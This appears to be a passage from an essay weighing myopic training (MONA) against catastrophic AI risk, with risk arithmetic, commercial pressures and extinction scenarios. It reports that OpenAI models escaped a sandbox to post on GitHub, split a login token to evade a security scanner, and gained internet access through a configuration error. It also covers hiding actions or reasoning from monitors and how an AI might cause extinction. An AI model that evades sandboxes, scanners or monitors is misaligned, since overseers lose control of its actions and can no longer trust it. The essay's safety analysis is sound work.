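Preventing one catastrophe doesn't help if another would have happened anyway. Suppose AI creates a 10 percent risk of catastrophe from misalignment and an independent 10 percent risk from misuse. The total risk is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9, or 19 percent rather than 20, because both would happen in 1 percent of cases. Removing all the misalignment risk would leave the 10 percent from misuse, so the total would fall by 9 percentage points, not 10.

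With 80 percent prevention and universal adoption, misalignment risk falls to 2 percent and total risk to 11.8 percent. That removes about 38 percent of the total, slightly less than the 40 percent in the table. The gap grows with the size of the risks. If each were 50 percent, the total would be 75 percent, and the same intervention would reduce it to 55 percent, removing only about 27 percent of it.

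This correction is needed when the motive share comes from a survey like the one in 2020, in which respondents judged what had caused an imagined catastrophe without having to consider whether something else would have caused one anyway.

The other correction is for misuse, which myopia might increase or reduce, for example through wider release or weaker long-term planning. That change has to be added or subtracted separately. Suppose the motive share is 0.5 and universal myopia removes 40 percent of the total risk before this correction. If myopia also makes the other half of the risk 10 percent worse, that adds back 5 percentage points, for a net reduction of 35 percent. If it makes that half 10 percent smaller, the net reduction is 45 percent.

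To cancel the benefit, myopia would have to make the other half of the risk 80 percent worse. That is a large increase, but doubling the number of users could cause it if all of that half came from misuse and the proportion of malicious users stayed the same. If only a quarter of the risk depends on the AI's own motives, an increase of about 27 percent in the rest is enough. The smaller that share is, the more carefully developers need to check that myopia doesn't make misuse worse.

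Cappelen and colleagues describe a more speculative downside of safety work in general. They imagine an AI that could destroy a small city, and a safety technology that stops it. Because nothing terrible happens, nobody bans further research, and a later system that can bypass the technology destroys humanity. They don't conclude that people should allow accidents, but they think safety research may make a ban less likely. This seems less of a concern for myopia than for most safeguards, because myopia mainly targets schemes that unfold over a long time and would leave many of the smaller, visible accidents that might alarm governments.

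### The commercial value of long tasks

Customers want AI that can finish long jobs, and companies train models to do them. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model designed to work by itself for very long periods. The model had disproved a geometry conjecture by Paul Erdős. OpenAI says the persistence that makes such models useful also gives them more opportunities to take unwanted actions.

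In one internal test, the model worked on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only on the company's messaging service, but the contest's instructions said to post them publicly on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in the isolated environment meant to block outside access, then posted its results on GitHub. Earlier models had given up on that part of the task.

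In another case, a security scanner stopped the model from using a login token to retrieve other systems' private solutions. The model split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them when the program ran, so the scanner never detected the whole token. It told the user that it was doing this to get around the scanner.

Neither case required the model to have a goal beyond its current task, so only a per-step cut-off might have helped. Under MONA, splitting the token would have needed the overseer's approval, like the compressed code in the ransomware example.

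OpenAI stopped internal use of the model and strengthened its safeguards. It turned the failures into new tests and trained the model to remember its instructions over long runs. It also added a monitor that checks the whole sequence of actions and can pause the session, because each step can look acceptable when the sequence is not. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more misbehaviour, and the company judged everything they missed to be low severity. It then restored limited access, and several weeks later it said it had seen no serious attempt to get round the safeguards.

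These remedies let OpenAI keep the model's long horizon. They also rely on detecting misbehaviour, which Farquhar and colleagues recommend for current systems but expect to become inadequate as AI improves. Farquhar and colleagues warn in particular against including a monitor's verdict in the reward during ordinary long-horizon training, unless the developer can tolerate a model that learns to hide its reasoning from the monitor. A developer could therefore use myopic training only where a monitor's verdict is part of the reward, which would be less burdensome than using it everywhere.

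OpenAI made a similar choice after a research model used a configuration error in September 2026 to gain limited internet access. It paused training of its most capable models, tightened its security and barred internet access during training. It resumed training on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* specifies that the resumed training included reinforcement learning, which MONA would change. The measures OpenAI announced were about containing the models.

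Few companies would give up their agents' progress on long tasks for a safeguard against a danger that they don't yet see in their products. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports OpenAI's estimate that in October 2026 its agents completed 35 percent of research tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, up from 13 percent in March. The median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rose from $1,500 in September to $2,400 in October. These are the company's own figures, and the agents still often need close supervision.

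OpenAI's rivals are also selling persistent AI systems. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Unveils Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 For Advanced Coding* describes models that can work independently for hours or days. It also describes a project in which nearly 1,000 agents formalised a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem within 30 hours with limited human help. ETV Bharat's *From Wearable Agent To Heavy Coding* (2026) compares OpenAI's always-on assistants, called dots, with Grok Bot and Meta's Muse.

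A developer that makes its own systems myopic can't make its rivals do the same. If a company with a quarter of the market made its systems myopic and half its customers left for far-sighted rivals, myopic systems would have 12.5 percent of the market instead of 25, and the figure in the second row of the table would fall from 10 percent to 5. Cappelen and colleagues describe AI development as a race that no single participant can stop, because a ban would need worldwide agreement and each participant wants the benefits of advanced AI. Requiring myopia would be easier than a ban because companies could still sell capable systems, but a company that ignored the requirement could still gain an advantage.

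Some commercial pressure also favors myopic designs. Customers don't want agents that cheat, and a developer can lose weeks of use of a model that breaks out of its environment. If MONA prevented these behaviors with little loss in performance, companies might adopt it without any concern for catastrophe, but nobody knows how much it would reduce performance on long commercial projects.

### Whether the benefit is overstated

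Myopia would fall well short of solving catastrophic AI risk. Even if every AI system were perfectly myopic, the risk outside the motive share would remain, and that is at least half of the total on the estimates used here. If a quarter of systems were myopic, total risk would fall by an illustrative 5 to 10 percent. That reduction would still be worthwhile, since few single measures could remove a twentieth of the risk of a global catastrophe.

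The charge is unfair to Farquhar and colleagues. They present MONA as a way to reduce multi-step reward hacking, say it "is not a silver bullet", and recommend combining it with methods that address one-step cheating. They think MONA might be "necessary (but not sufficient)" if models became able to copy themselves, or if developers could no longer detect or correct important kinds of reward hacking. Their experiments support the narrower claim that myopic training removes the incentive for multi-step cheating, at least on small tasks.

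Myopia protects against some kinds of deception better than others. If the trained system really is short-sighted, it has no reason to feign good behaviour for months while waiting for power. But myopia does much less to stop an agent from fooling a scorer to pass the test it is taking now.

A developer would also overstate the benefit if it cited myopia as a reason to release a model's weights, since fine-tuning can undo the myopia.

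### Other remedies for misuse

Defenders of myopia can reply that it doesn't have to solve misuse, because misuse has other remedies. Developers can limit access, monitor how people use their models and close accounts, and governments can prosecute offenders. Anthropic, for example, offers one underlying model as two products. Claude Fable 5.2 has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology and is available to everyone, while Claude Mythos 5.2 gives approved organisations more access to sensitive abilities. Such an approval process could distinguish the hospital administrator from the extortionist, which a model can't do if both ask the same question.

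If these remedies work, myopia would remove a larger share of the risk that remains. Suppose the motive share is 0.5 and the remedies remove 60 percent of the other half of the risk. Total risk falls from 100 units to 70, and 50 of those depend on the AI's lasting aims. If every AI were myopic and myopia prevented 80 percent of the risk from lasting aims, it would remove 40 of the 70 units, or about 57 percent.

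But it isn't clear that misuse is easier to reduce than misalignment. The experts in the 2025 Delphi study expected cost-effective measures to reduce misalignment risk and the risk from weapons and cyberattacks by almost the same proportion, though they may have counted alignment techniques such as myopia among those measures.

The usual remedies also work badly against the most powerful potential misusers. A government or AI company that controls its own systems can ignore access limits and switch off monitoring. Monitoring for misalignment has weaknesses too. The safety organisations METR and Redwood Research found a flaw that OpenAI's agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws that affected its production safeguards, though the two organisations hadn't verified this. Myopia has an advantage here because it is meant to remove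 the motive for such evasion, without anyone having to detect it.

### Whether misalignment dominates extinction

Defenders can also argue that misalignment accounts for most of the very worst outcomes, so myopia matters more than the share of all catastrophes it could prevent suggests. Extinction is the clearest test of this argument. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, RAND Corporation scientist Michael Vermeer describes what a small team he led found when it tried to work out how an AI could kill everyone.

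The team considered nuclear war, engineered diseases and climate change. It concluded that even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 nuclear warheads, some people would probably survive. A disease that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. A combination of diseases could probably kill nearly everyone, but the AI would still have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. The team found that a few hundred megatons of certain very powerful greenhouse gases could make the whole planet uninhabitable, if an AI could get them produced without anyone stopping it.

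Vermeer's team concluded that an AI would need four things to succeed:

- the objective of causing extinction;
- control of the physical systems that create the threat, such as chemical plants;
- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide its actions for long enough;
- the ability to keep going without people to support it.

This is fairly strong support for the defence. None of the scenarios could happen by accident, and most of the requirements suit an AI with a lasting aim. The last requirement would be especially hard for a myopic AI to meet. In most misuse a person keeps pursuing the goal, but as people died, fewer would be left to assign the AI its next task. A program could go on giving instructions, as it could after a ruler's death, but it would have to keep running as the society that maintained its computers collapsed.

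However, the study doesn't show that misalignment is the more likely cause. The team asked whether an AI could cause extinction, not whether it would try. A person who wanted everyone dead could give an AI that objective, and Vermeer thinks it plausible that someone could create an AI with all four abilities, perhaps unintentionally. If a person deliberately gave an AI this goal and the AI pursued it for years, the catastrophe would be misuse but would also count in the motive share. Myopia could prevent it only if that person used a myopic AI, which they would have good reason to avoid.

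The best-known numerical support comes from the philosopher Toby Ord. In *The Precipice*, he put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about one in six, or 17 percent, and attributed roughly 10 of those percentage points, about 60 percent of the total, to AI that is not aligned with human values. But Ord was comparing misaligned AI with every other danger, including natural ones, not specifically with the misuse of AI. He also warned that his figures should only show the right order of magnitude. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* reproduces this caveat. If his figure for misaligned AI were three times too high, its share of the total would fall to about a third.

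Extinction is also only one of the worst outcomes. Cappelen and colleagues count a permanent loss of human autonomy to AI as a failure to survive, and a lasting dictatorship could be about as bad. People could plausibly bring about a dictatorship with AI that has no lasting aims, so the case for attributing the risk to misalignment is weaker for dictatorship than for extinction.

A higher motive share is therefore reasonable for extinction than for other catastrophes. If that share were 0.9, universal myopia with 80 percent prevention would remove 72 percent of the extinction risk from AI, and myopia in a quarter of systems would remove 18 percent. The 18 percent may be too high, because a single far-sighted system could cause extinction.
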